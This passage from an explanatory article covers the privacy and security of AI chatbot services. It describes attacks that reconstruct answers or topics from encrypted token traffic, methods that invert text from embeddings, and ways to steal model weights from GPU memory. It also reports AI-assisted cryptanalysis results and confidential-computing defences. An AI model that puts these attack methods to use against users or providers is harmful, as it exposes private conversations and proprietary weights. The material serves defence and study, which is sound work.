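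The Chinese company MiniMax later said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ones marked zero data retention (ZDR), and had visited some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax deleted the recorded links and turned off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

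OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many providers, responded to the study by removing three providers and withdrawing ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself, and the company plans to run similar tests regularly. OpenRouter also lists a security notice from Phala, which runs models inside protected hardware.

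A ZDR setting is still worth using because it leaves less for a later thief to find. But it only works if every company that handles the prompt honours it, and Dragos notes that each of them can see the whole prompt. Sending the prompt directly to the company that runs the model means fewer companies see it. Leaving passwords and access keys out of prompts limits the damage if one of the companies has a leak.

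### What packet sizes and timing reveal

An eavesdropper on the network cannot copy prompts in this way, but can still measure the encrypted traffic. AES-GCM does not hide the length of the plaintext, because the tag it adds is always the same size. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece so that users can start reading straight away. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size shows how many characters the token has.

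Suppose every packet has 150 bytes of overhead, and an eavesdropper records packets of 153, 157, 154, 152 and 157 bytes. The tokens must be 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters long, counting the space in front of a word. "You should see a doctor" and "She cannot ask a friend" both fit these lengths, as do many other sentences, so the eavesdropper needs a way to judge which is most likely.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to turn sequences of token lengths into sentences. They trained them on answers from the kind of assistant they wanted to attack, which anyone with an account can collect. Assistants tend to repeat the same phrases, which makes guessing easier. One model reconstructed the first sentence of an answer, and another reconstructed each later sentence using the one before it. The attack reconstructed 29% of answers accurately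 and identified the topic of 55%. It worked on traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It recovered only the chatbot's side of the conversation, but an eavesdropper can infer a lot about the question from an answer about the symptoms of an illness.

OpenAI and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, responded by padding each token with meaningless characters to disguise its length. An average of 16 bytes of padding per token makes a 500-token answer only 8 KB larger. Some providers also send several tokens together, which hides where one ends and the next begins.

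In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could learn the topic of an encrypted conversation without reconstructing any words (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent these to 28 models and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets that came back. They then trained programs called classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from those measurements alone. On many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of these conversations they found with how often they were right when they flagged one.

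A high score of this kind can be misleading when the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others will raise about ten false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore simulated that situation and set the classifier to flag only the most likely matches. For many models, every flagged conversation was then on the target topic, and the classifier still found between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. A government or internet provider could use this to pick out some of the people asking about a banned subject. The experiment covered one topic chosen in advance by the attacker, and longer conversations that move between subjects may be harder to classify.

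The researchers tested random padding, grouping tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Random padding blurs the size of each packet, but a long answer still produces more traffic than a short one. Making all packets the same size hides the token lengths but not the number of packets or the pauses between them. A provider could hide most of the pattern by padding the complete answer to a standard length before sending it, but users would then wait longer for the first word. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures after the researchers contacted them. These make the attack harder but leave some differences in size and timing.

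### Why a search index needs encryption

A chatbot's document index contains lists of numbers called embeddings, each typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Embeddings look meaningless to a person, so a company might encrypt its documents but treat the index as harmless.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that short passages can often be reconstructed from their embeddings. The method starts with a rough guess at the original text and computes the embedding of that guess. A trained model compares this embedding with the stolen one and rewrites the guess to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. On short extracts from clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names. Exact recovery was much less common with longer passages, but a partial reconstruction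 can still reveal who a document is about.

The attack requires access to the program that made the embeddings, so the thief can test each guess. Many companies use well-known programs that anyone can download or pay to use. Keeping the program secret is only a partial defence. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from an unknown program into those of a known one and extracted information about the underlying documents.

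An index therefore needs the same encryption, access limits and deletion rules as the documents it represents. If a user deletes a file but the company keeps the file's embeddings, much of the content may still be recoverable. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to embeddings made their attack far less successful without making search much worse, though an attacker could train a new model on noisy examples. Encrypting the index on disk does not protect it during a search, because ordinary search software has to read the stored embeddings in plaintext to compare them with the question's embedding.

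### What the GDPR says about encryption

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers all this material if it relates to an identifiable person. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk, taking into account cost and the current state of technology. It lists encryption as an example but does not require it in every case or prescribe a cipher. An organisation that encrypts its disks may still break the rule if it gives too many employees access to the data.

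Article 34 requires an organisation to tell the people affected by a breach without undue delay if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation does not have to tell them if it had made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorisation, for instance by encrypting it. A provider that loses an encrypted backup can normally rely on this exception as long as the key is safe. It cannot rely on it if an intruder copies prompts from a running server or downloads them with a stolen login, because the intruder then has readable text.

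## Could the ciphers themselves be broken?

An encrypted backup stays unreadable only as long as nobody can break the cipher. Chatbot companies use two kinds of cryptography. AES, a symmetric cipher, encrypts stored weights and chats and most network traffic. Public-key methods, which are much more vulnerable, encrypt some stored keys, sign certificates and software, and let a phone and a server agree on an AES key.

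If someone broke AES, a thief could read every encrypted disk. Most stolen disks would stay unreadable if only the public-key methods were broken, because envelope encryption usually also uses AES to wrap the data key. But an eavesdropper could then work out the AES key for a recorded connection, and an attacker could forge the signatures that phones and servers rely on.

### Why public-key methods are easier to attack

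A public-key method needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without a secret. Mathematicians have found only a handful of suitable problems. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists. Symmetric ciphers don't need this kind of mathematical structure. Their designers can scramble data in any way they like, provided that the key reverses every step, which leaves an attacker little structure to exploit.

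RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, shows how structure helps an attacker. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of physical systems, could find the primes by looking for a repeating pattern.

The factors of 15 can be found from a repeating pattern. Dividing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and further powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2 and so on, which repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. An ordinary computer would take far too long to find the repeat for a number hundreds of digits long, but a large enough quantum computer could find it quickly. A variant of this method recovers the secret numbers in Diffie–Hellman,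 including the elliptic-curve version. Longer keys barely help, because doubling their length gives the quantum computer only about eight times as much work.

Nobody has found a pattern like this in AES. The best general quantum attack is Grover's search, which finds one key among N possibilities in about √N steps. For AES-256 that means about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸. A quantum computer running a billion steps per second would need about 10²² years, and a million of them would make the search only a thousand times faster. No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes in use, let alone AES-256.

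### The attacks on HAWK, AES and RSA

An attacker may not need a quantum computer if someone finds better mathematical attacks that run on ordinary computers, and AI models began to find some in 2026.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing data. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental, and no production system used it. NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack if anyone could find it efficiently. Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for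 roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management.

The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the published code should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version the designers provided as a challenge. Attacking the larger versions remains impractical, but their keys would have to be twice as long to regain the intended security. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

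The second result in Anthropic's July announcement concerned AES, but it does not threaten encrypted weights. Claude made the best known attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, which normally has ten rounds, between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack still needs the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing, whereas a 140 GB model contains only about 2³³ blocks. Green calls the result a small increment in knowledge.

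In September, AI agents twice helped break the public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Weis warned that many organisations with large fleets of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

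Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits. The standard formula for the best known factoring method implies that a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. The new record is therefore a good reason to retire any forgotten 1,024-bit keys, but it is far from a threat to keys of the usual size.

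### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December

On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about the findings.

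Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. The companies promptly reported the flaws to the US government and say they are not an immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to replace the affected kind of cryptography in their own systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

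Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact discovery dates. They also did not estimate the resources an attack would require or say whether they had found the same weakness. Outsiders therefore cannot check how serious the findings are.

The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. These standards are public-key methods that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers. The statement does not mention AES, but the companies advise adopting the post-quantum standards, which replace only public-key methods and would not fix a flaw in AES. This suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key cryptography.

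Cryptographers disagree about which methods are affected. The NSA's technical guidance lists algorithms that operators of sensitive government systems should look for. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the list covers the 256-bit elliptic curves behind most secure web connections but leaves out RSA, and concludes that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because earlier NSA guidance already required larger curves or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.

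Other clues do not settle the matter. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Both reports could be right if Prince was being cautious. A chatbot company has to replace both RSA and elliptic curves anyway, so it does not need to know the answer before acting.

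### How safe are the replacements?

The two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are based on lattices, and recovering an ML-KEM secret amounts to solving equations that contain small errors. If the secret numbers were 4 and 9, one exact equation would be 2 × 4 + 5 × 9 = 53, but the public version would give 54. School algebra could find both numbers from two exact equations. That method fails when the equations contain errors, and ML-KEM has at least 512 secret numbers.

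In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the type of lattice used in these standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that the attack works well only on lattices far larger than the standard ones. Against even the smallest standard versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much worse than older attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to this work.

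The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. In a hybrid key exchange, the phone and server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then derive the AES key from both. An eavesdropper has to break both to get the key.

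### Recording now and decrypting later

A new attack can also expose old messages. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to the NSA press release quoted by Tsai. An eavesdropper saves the numbers that a phone and server exchange at the start of a connection, such as the 8 and 19 in the earlier example, along with the AES ciphertext that follows. If someone later finds a way to recover the secret numbers, the eavesdropper can calculate the shared key and decrypt the recording without breaking AES. Upgrading the phone and server afterwards does not protect the recorded messages because the eavesdropper still has the old copy, as Hurst points out.

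Conversations suit this kind of attack because they take up little space and can stay sensitive for decades. At 10 KB each, 100 million of them fit on a one-terabyte disk. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness, a crime or an affair at 25 may still want to keep it secret at 60. A conversation sent in December 2026 that has to stay private for 35 years is safe only if nobody breaks its key exchange before December 2061. Each modern connection uses a fresh key, so an eavesdropper has to break every recording separately. If that is expensive at first, politicians and company directors are at greater risk than most users.

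Weights are a poorer target than chats. An eavesdropper has to record the whole transfer, perhaps a terabyte, and weights cross an outside network far less often. They also lose commercial value quickly. GPT-4 was expensive to train, but anyone can now download a more capable model for free. If a company's weights are worth stealing for three years, the key exchange that protected their transfer only has to stay unbroken that long. Models trained on private material are an exception. A hospital's model may have memorised parts of patients' records, which stay sensitive long after the model is obsolete.

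Forging a signature in 2035 does not reveal anything sent in 2026. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives this as the reason companies have adopted ML-KEM faster than ML-DSA. Most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, already support ML-KEM.

Replacing the signature schemes becomes urgent once an attack on them works on ordinary computers. An attacker could then impersonate the chatbot's server and collect login details, or sign a malicious update that runs where the weights are already decrypted. The same attack could also work on the signatures that protected hardware uses to prove what software it is running.

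### What a chatbot operator has to replace

The NSA advises starting with an inventory of the cryptography in use, as R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes. The published facts suggest the changes below for a chatbot company.

| Part of the service | Usual method | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, chats and backups | AES-256 | Keep |
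| Data keys wrapped with a symmetric master key | AES-256 | Keep |
| Data keys wrapped with a public key | RSA or elliptic curves | Re-encrypt the data under a new key and wrap that with ML-KEM |
| Key exchange for connections | Elliptic curves | Add ML-KEM now, as a hybrid |
| Certificates and software signatures | RSA or elliptic curves | Move to ML-DSA as support arrives |

The company does not have to re-encrypt terabytes of weights if it has used only AES to protect them and their keys. Adding ML-KEM to connections is fairly simple where the software supports it. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, Valsorda recommends 3,072-bit RSA or the larger elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap.

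Replacing signatures takes longer because every phone, server and program that checks them has to change too. Hurst warns that even a device that accepts the new signatures stays exposed until it stops accepting the old ones, because an attacker can forge those. Some hardware needs a new circuit board to change how it checks its own software.

The US government's deadlines are later than those Anthropic and OpenAI have set for themselves. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an executive order from June requires the most important systems to use post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. An operator that handles intimate conversations has good reason to upgrade its key exchange well before 2030, because an eavesdropper who records chats sent without ML-KEM may one day be able to read them.

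After upgrading, the company should also replace any passwords and API keys sent over the older connections, so that the old ones no longer work if someone decrypts a recording years later.

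## Can a model run without the machine's operator seeing inside?

Whoever controls a chatbot's server can read the decrypted weights and prompts from its memory, however strong the cipher. Many chatbot companies rent servers from a cloud company, which controls the hypervisor, the program that splits one physical computer into several virtual machines. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the hypervisor, the host's operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can normally read a prompt while the model processes it.

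The weights are exposed for much longer. When the service starts, the server copies them into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. The weights stay there in plaintext, unchanged, while the model answers possibly millions of requests.

### How CloakLM scatters the weights

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers a model company that rents servers in someone else's data centre. The company trusts the operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers on the machine that runs its model, but not the hardware and other machines around it. An attacker might control another customer's machine on the same network, control a GPU on the same high-speed links, or attach a listening device to the circuit between the processor and the GPU.

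Such an attacker gets raw bytes, with no record of which bytes belong to which part of the model. The bytes are often enough to rebuild the model, because common software stores the weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable order.

CloakLM breaks up this layout by shuffling the order of the model's layers during loading and spreading the weights over randomly chosen 2 MB blocks of memory, called pages. The GPU already uses a table to translate a program's addresses into physical locations, so the program can still find every weight. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the link between processor and GPU with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory over it.

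Jain and colleagues first attacked an unprotected server. They copied the GPU's memory and reordered its contents until the rebuilt model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could rebuild models of up to 11 GB. With CloakLM running, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. They also simulated a listening device, which recovered a small image-type classifier perfectly from unprotected traffic. After shuffling, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two possible answers.

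The protection added about nine seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-weight model and did not slow its answers. But each page still holds weights in plaintext and in the right order, about a million of them if each takes two bytes. A thief who could tell which pages belong together, perhaps by comparing them with a public model from the same family, might need far fewer attempts. The dummy traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would not stop a thief with hours to copy the data.

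Jain and colleagues aim to make theft difficult, not impossible, and they do not try to stop attackers who can read the address table or control the hypervisor. A cloud operator controls the hypervisor, so a company that wants to keep its weights from the operator needs something stronger than scattering.

### From a sealed machine to the release of the key

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the machine's operator from seeing inside. The company runs its software in a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE large enough to hold a complete operating system. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells such a service, the processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key it generates internally and never releases. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

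A large model also needs GPUs, which are chips separate from the processor. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks outside access to their memory and turns off the tools engineers use to inspect running programs. The processor and GPU set up a shared key when they start and encrypt the data passing between them. In servers with several Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA's current generation, the GPUs also encrypt what they send to one another.

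Sources disagree on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid, who measured speed but did not test security, write that weights stay encrypted there. Jain and colleagues, citing a security study, say that the GPU controls access to this memory but stores the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone who could read the memory chips directly would get the weights.

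The company now has a sealed machine, but it also needs proof that the right software is running inside. As the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that loads the model. The hardware puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Producing and checking this report is called attestation.

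The GPU needs its own check. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU must include in its signed report so that an attacker cannot replay an old one. The verifier then confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's published list. Checking both the processor and the GPU took about 1.2 seconds, but the test skipped some checks that the software did not yet support and ran the verifier on the same computer to avoid network delays.

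To get the key to the weights, the sealed machine creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The key service checks the report, and only then unwraps the weights' data key and encrypts it with that public key. The reply may pass through the operator's network, but only the sealed machine has the private key needed to read it.

If an administrator adds a line of code to the loading program to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the program's fingerprint changes, so the key service does not release the key and the weights stay encrypted. In the simpler arrangement described earlier, where the service checks only the account, the altered program would receive the key.

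The protection can still fail if administrators have a permitted way into the sealed machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a program that starts and supervises other programs. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read data there. To prevent this, they check the fingerprint of the individual application as well as the machine, give the key only to that application, and turn off the operating system's ability to copy out memory. The extra check took about 15 milliseconds.

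### A user's prompt in the sealed machine

The same hardware can protect a prompt, but in this case the user's side checks the machine. In Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, the sealed machine starts up and creates a key pair for messages. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, the private key never reaches Cohere.

When the employee asks about parental leave, a small program on the employer's side requests the sealed machine's public key and attestation report. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways of checking the report. If the server has an AMD processor, the employer's program checks the processor's evidence itself and uses NVIDIA's service to check the GPU. If it has an Intel processor, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes. In either case, the program sends the question only if the fingerprints match an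 approved list.

If the sealed machine passes attestation, the user's program encrypts the question with that machine's public key, so the load balancer cannot read it. The sealed machine decrypts the question, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer. Busy services need several such machines, and each shares its key for decrypting messages only with others that have passed attestation.

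Cohere and the cloud company can still see which model the employer uses, how much data passes and when, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. They can also switch the machine off.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program keeps user data private. A program with an approved fingerprint could still write every question to a log. Cohere therefore describes its code as open source and reproducible, meaning outsiders can build it from the published source and check that the fingerprints match. Some firmware from the hardware vendors and cloud platform remains closed, so customers have to trust it without inspecting it.

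Updates are another weak point. On AMD servers, the employer's program downloads new approved lists automatically and installs them if their signatures are valid. If Cohere's release process approved a harmful version, the program would accept it. The release would appear in a public log, but that protects customers only if somebody reads the log and examines the new code.

### Protecting the user, the owner or both

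A service that uses confidential computing may protect only one party. To protect users, it must keep their prompts and answers unreadable to the companies that run it, as a hospital might want when it sends patient notes to an outside model. The model's owner can keep a plaintext copy of the weights elsewhere without weakening that protection.

A model's owner needs a different guarantee when the model runs on someone else's computers. The weights must arrive encrypted, and the key must go only to a program the owner has approved. This may not protect users at all. If the cloud company decrypts their prompts at the edge of its network before passing them to the sealed machine, it can read every prompt even though it cannot read the weights.

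NVIDIA has published a design intended to protect both the supplier's model weights and the operator's data. Suppose a bank wants to run a commercial model in its own building. The supplier sends the weights encrypted and keeps control of the key. The bank decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and what the system may log. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the bank does not get the unencrypted weights or the key, and the supplier does not get access to the bank's data stores or logs.

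The program that runs inside the sealed machine is still a problem, because it handles both sides' secrets. If the supplier writes it, the bank has to know that it does not send the bank's questions back to the supplier. If the bank could change it, the supplier would have to worry that the bank might use it to take the weights.

### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a general design for addressing this problem. The design's three components are the service that runs the model, the procedure that encrypts the weights beforehand, and the environment in which engineers build the protected program.

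The protected program should be small and general. It should decrypt the weights and prompts, run the model, return the answers, and do nothing else with what it decrypts. It should contain no secrets of its own, because others will be able to examine its code. If it works with many models, it rarely has to change, so there are fewer new versions to inspect.

Everyone whose secrets the program handles should be able to read its source code and needs to know that the finished program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build like Cohere's. Without one, whoever builds the program could add a hidden function that is not in the published source.

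Where the key to the weights is kept matters just as much. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient place and may already be able to check attestation reports. But a thief who takes over the model owner's administrator account with that company can find the encrypted weights, change the rule that limits the key to the sealed machine, and decrypt the weights somewhere else, even if the hardware works perfectly.

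The owner can instead run a key service on its own computers, which removes the danger from the cloud account, but the owner must then build the service securely. A third option is to create and keep the key inside a TEE, which RAND's recommendations effectively require for models that need protection from the strongest attackers. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights.

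Plaintext copies of a model may remain on the ordinary servers where its owner trained it, and a forgotten copy would be easier to steal than the encrypted one. The owner can destroy those copies after encrypting the model, or run the last stages of training inside a TEE so that even its own staff never have the plaintext weights.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design the company was exploring for its own use. A small trusted loader runs in a separate virtual machine and passes work to the AI chips. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and an internal server has signed. Most of the serving software stays outside that virtual machine, where engineers can change it often without being able to read the weights.

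That version would not have shut out the cloud company completely. Some of the AI chips could not yet share encrypted memory with the main processor, so Anthropic expected to rely on its cloud suppliers to secure the building and the hypervisor. Prompts would also be in plaintext on a second server, which prepares them for the model. Anthropic presented the design as early research, not a product.

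Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many ways such a system could fail, including flaws in the processor, GPU or hypervisor, tampering with the hardware before delivery, and failures in the cryptography. The company that runs the model can do little about these risks except install fixes quickly and, for the most dangerous models, pay experts to look for flaws first.

Other failures would be the company's own fault. It might leave on a debugging mode that lets outsiders inspect the sealed machine, or make a mistake in the code that reads prompts. It might fix a flaw in the loader but forget to remove the old version from the approved list. An attacker could then start the old version, which still passes attestation, and use the flaw to get the weights. An intruder in the build environment could put malicious code into a program before anyone takes its fingerprint, much as the TanStack attackers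 got valid signatures for their packages. Attacks on real protected hardware have succeeded by several of these routes.

### What the protection costs

The best measurements on current hardware come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX, and ran each test with the protection on and off and everything else unchanged. The table shows how much the protection reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second. The last row comes from Schambach and colleagues, who used an older GPU.

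| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 1 B200 | Modified software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 1 B200 | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests | 2–3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1 B200 | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 B200s | 32 requests, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
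| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 B200s | 32 requests, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 B200s | 32 requests, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 H200 | 1 to 64 requests, answers of 128 tokens | 35–63% |

Protection hardly slows the calculations. On a single GPU, most of the slowdown comes from communication with the main processor. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 millionths of a second longer when the link is encrypted. In one test, a common program for running models sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds. Without protection, each step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay cut throughput by a third.

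Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a series of commands once and then starting the series with a single command. In an artificial test with about 180 commands per step, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The loss with Qwen3 has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker program, which removed nearly all of the delay. Nemotron cannot overlap these steps even without protection, so confidential mode slowed it much less.

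When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read the prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so the average overhead per token is lower for long answers. Splitting MiniMax over four GPUs instead of eight halved this overhead and still gave 94% of the throughput.

Small models on poorly adapted software slow down most because each step is short, which probably explains much of the high figure for Llama on the H200. The two studies also used different software and answer lengths, so the difference between their results does not show how much NVIDIA improved its hardware.

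Loading a protected model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. At those speeds, the 140 GB model from the earlier example would take 14 to 40 seconds to reach the GPU instead of about three. This delay would make little difference to a service that keeps the model loaded for weeks.

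A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each would fit into the eight B200s' combined memory of about 1.46 terabytes. A larger model, or a service that divides its work among several servers, needs fast links between servers. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slower alternative. Their results show that confidential computing is affordable for many models, but not what it would cost the very largest services.

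### Which chatbots already use it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device, and aims to keep both intruders and Apple's own staff from reading them. Its servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system with no general way for administrators to log in. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and a device sends its request only to servers that prove they are running a published version.

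Google and Meta introduced similar services in 2025. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features on Pixel phones. Meta's Private Processing uses confidential virtual machines to run optional WhatsApp features, such as summaries of unread messages. Both companies designed their systems to keep users' data from the company itself. This matters especially for WhatsApp because its ordinary messages are end-to-end encrypted.

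Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, began testing protected models in its assistant, Leo, in November 2025. An outside company, NEAR AI, runs the model on Intel and NVIDIA hardware in confidential mode. In the first version, Brave checked the attestation on users' behalf, so they had to trust Brave to do it properly. The model was DeepSeek V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, so there were no secret weights to protect.

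Cohere launched its encrypted Model Vault for businesses on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge over the standard version, as Kerner reported. It is meant to prevent Cohere, the cloud company and other customers from seeing prompts and answers. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that the encrypted version may not stop, including leaks through timing and close physical examination of the chips. Cohere says that with zero data retention also on, it would have no plaintext to produce if someone tried to compel it to hand over conversations.

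OpenAI's Private Inference is at an earlier stage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI first presented the wider programme on 29 September and began a trial with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Prompts and answers are decrypted only inside isolated hardware whose security customers can verify, and OpenAI should not be able to read them. 凤凰网 describes the product as an alpha version with no published price. OpenAI offers it alongside the automated safety checks for customers with zero data retention.

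| Service | Who should be unable to read user data | Promise about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple and intruders in its data centres | None to an outside model owner |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | None to an outside model owner |
| Meta Private Processing | Meta, including WhatsApp | None to an outside model owner |
| Brave Leo's protected model | The company running the servers | None needed, as the weights are public |
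| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere, the cloud company and other customers | Not covered |
| OpenAI Private Inference | OpenAI | Not part of the announced promise |

All six services make their promise to users. Their hardware may also make it harder for a cloud administrator to copy weights from a running server, but before relying on that, the model's owner would need to encrypt the weights and set strict rules for releasing the decryption key.

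## How has protected hardware been broken or bypassed?

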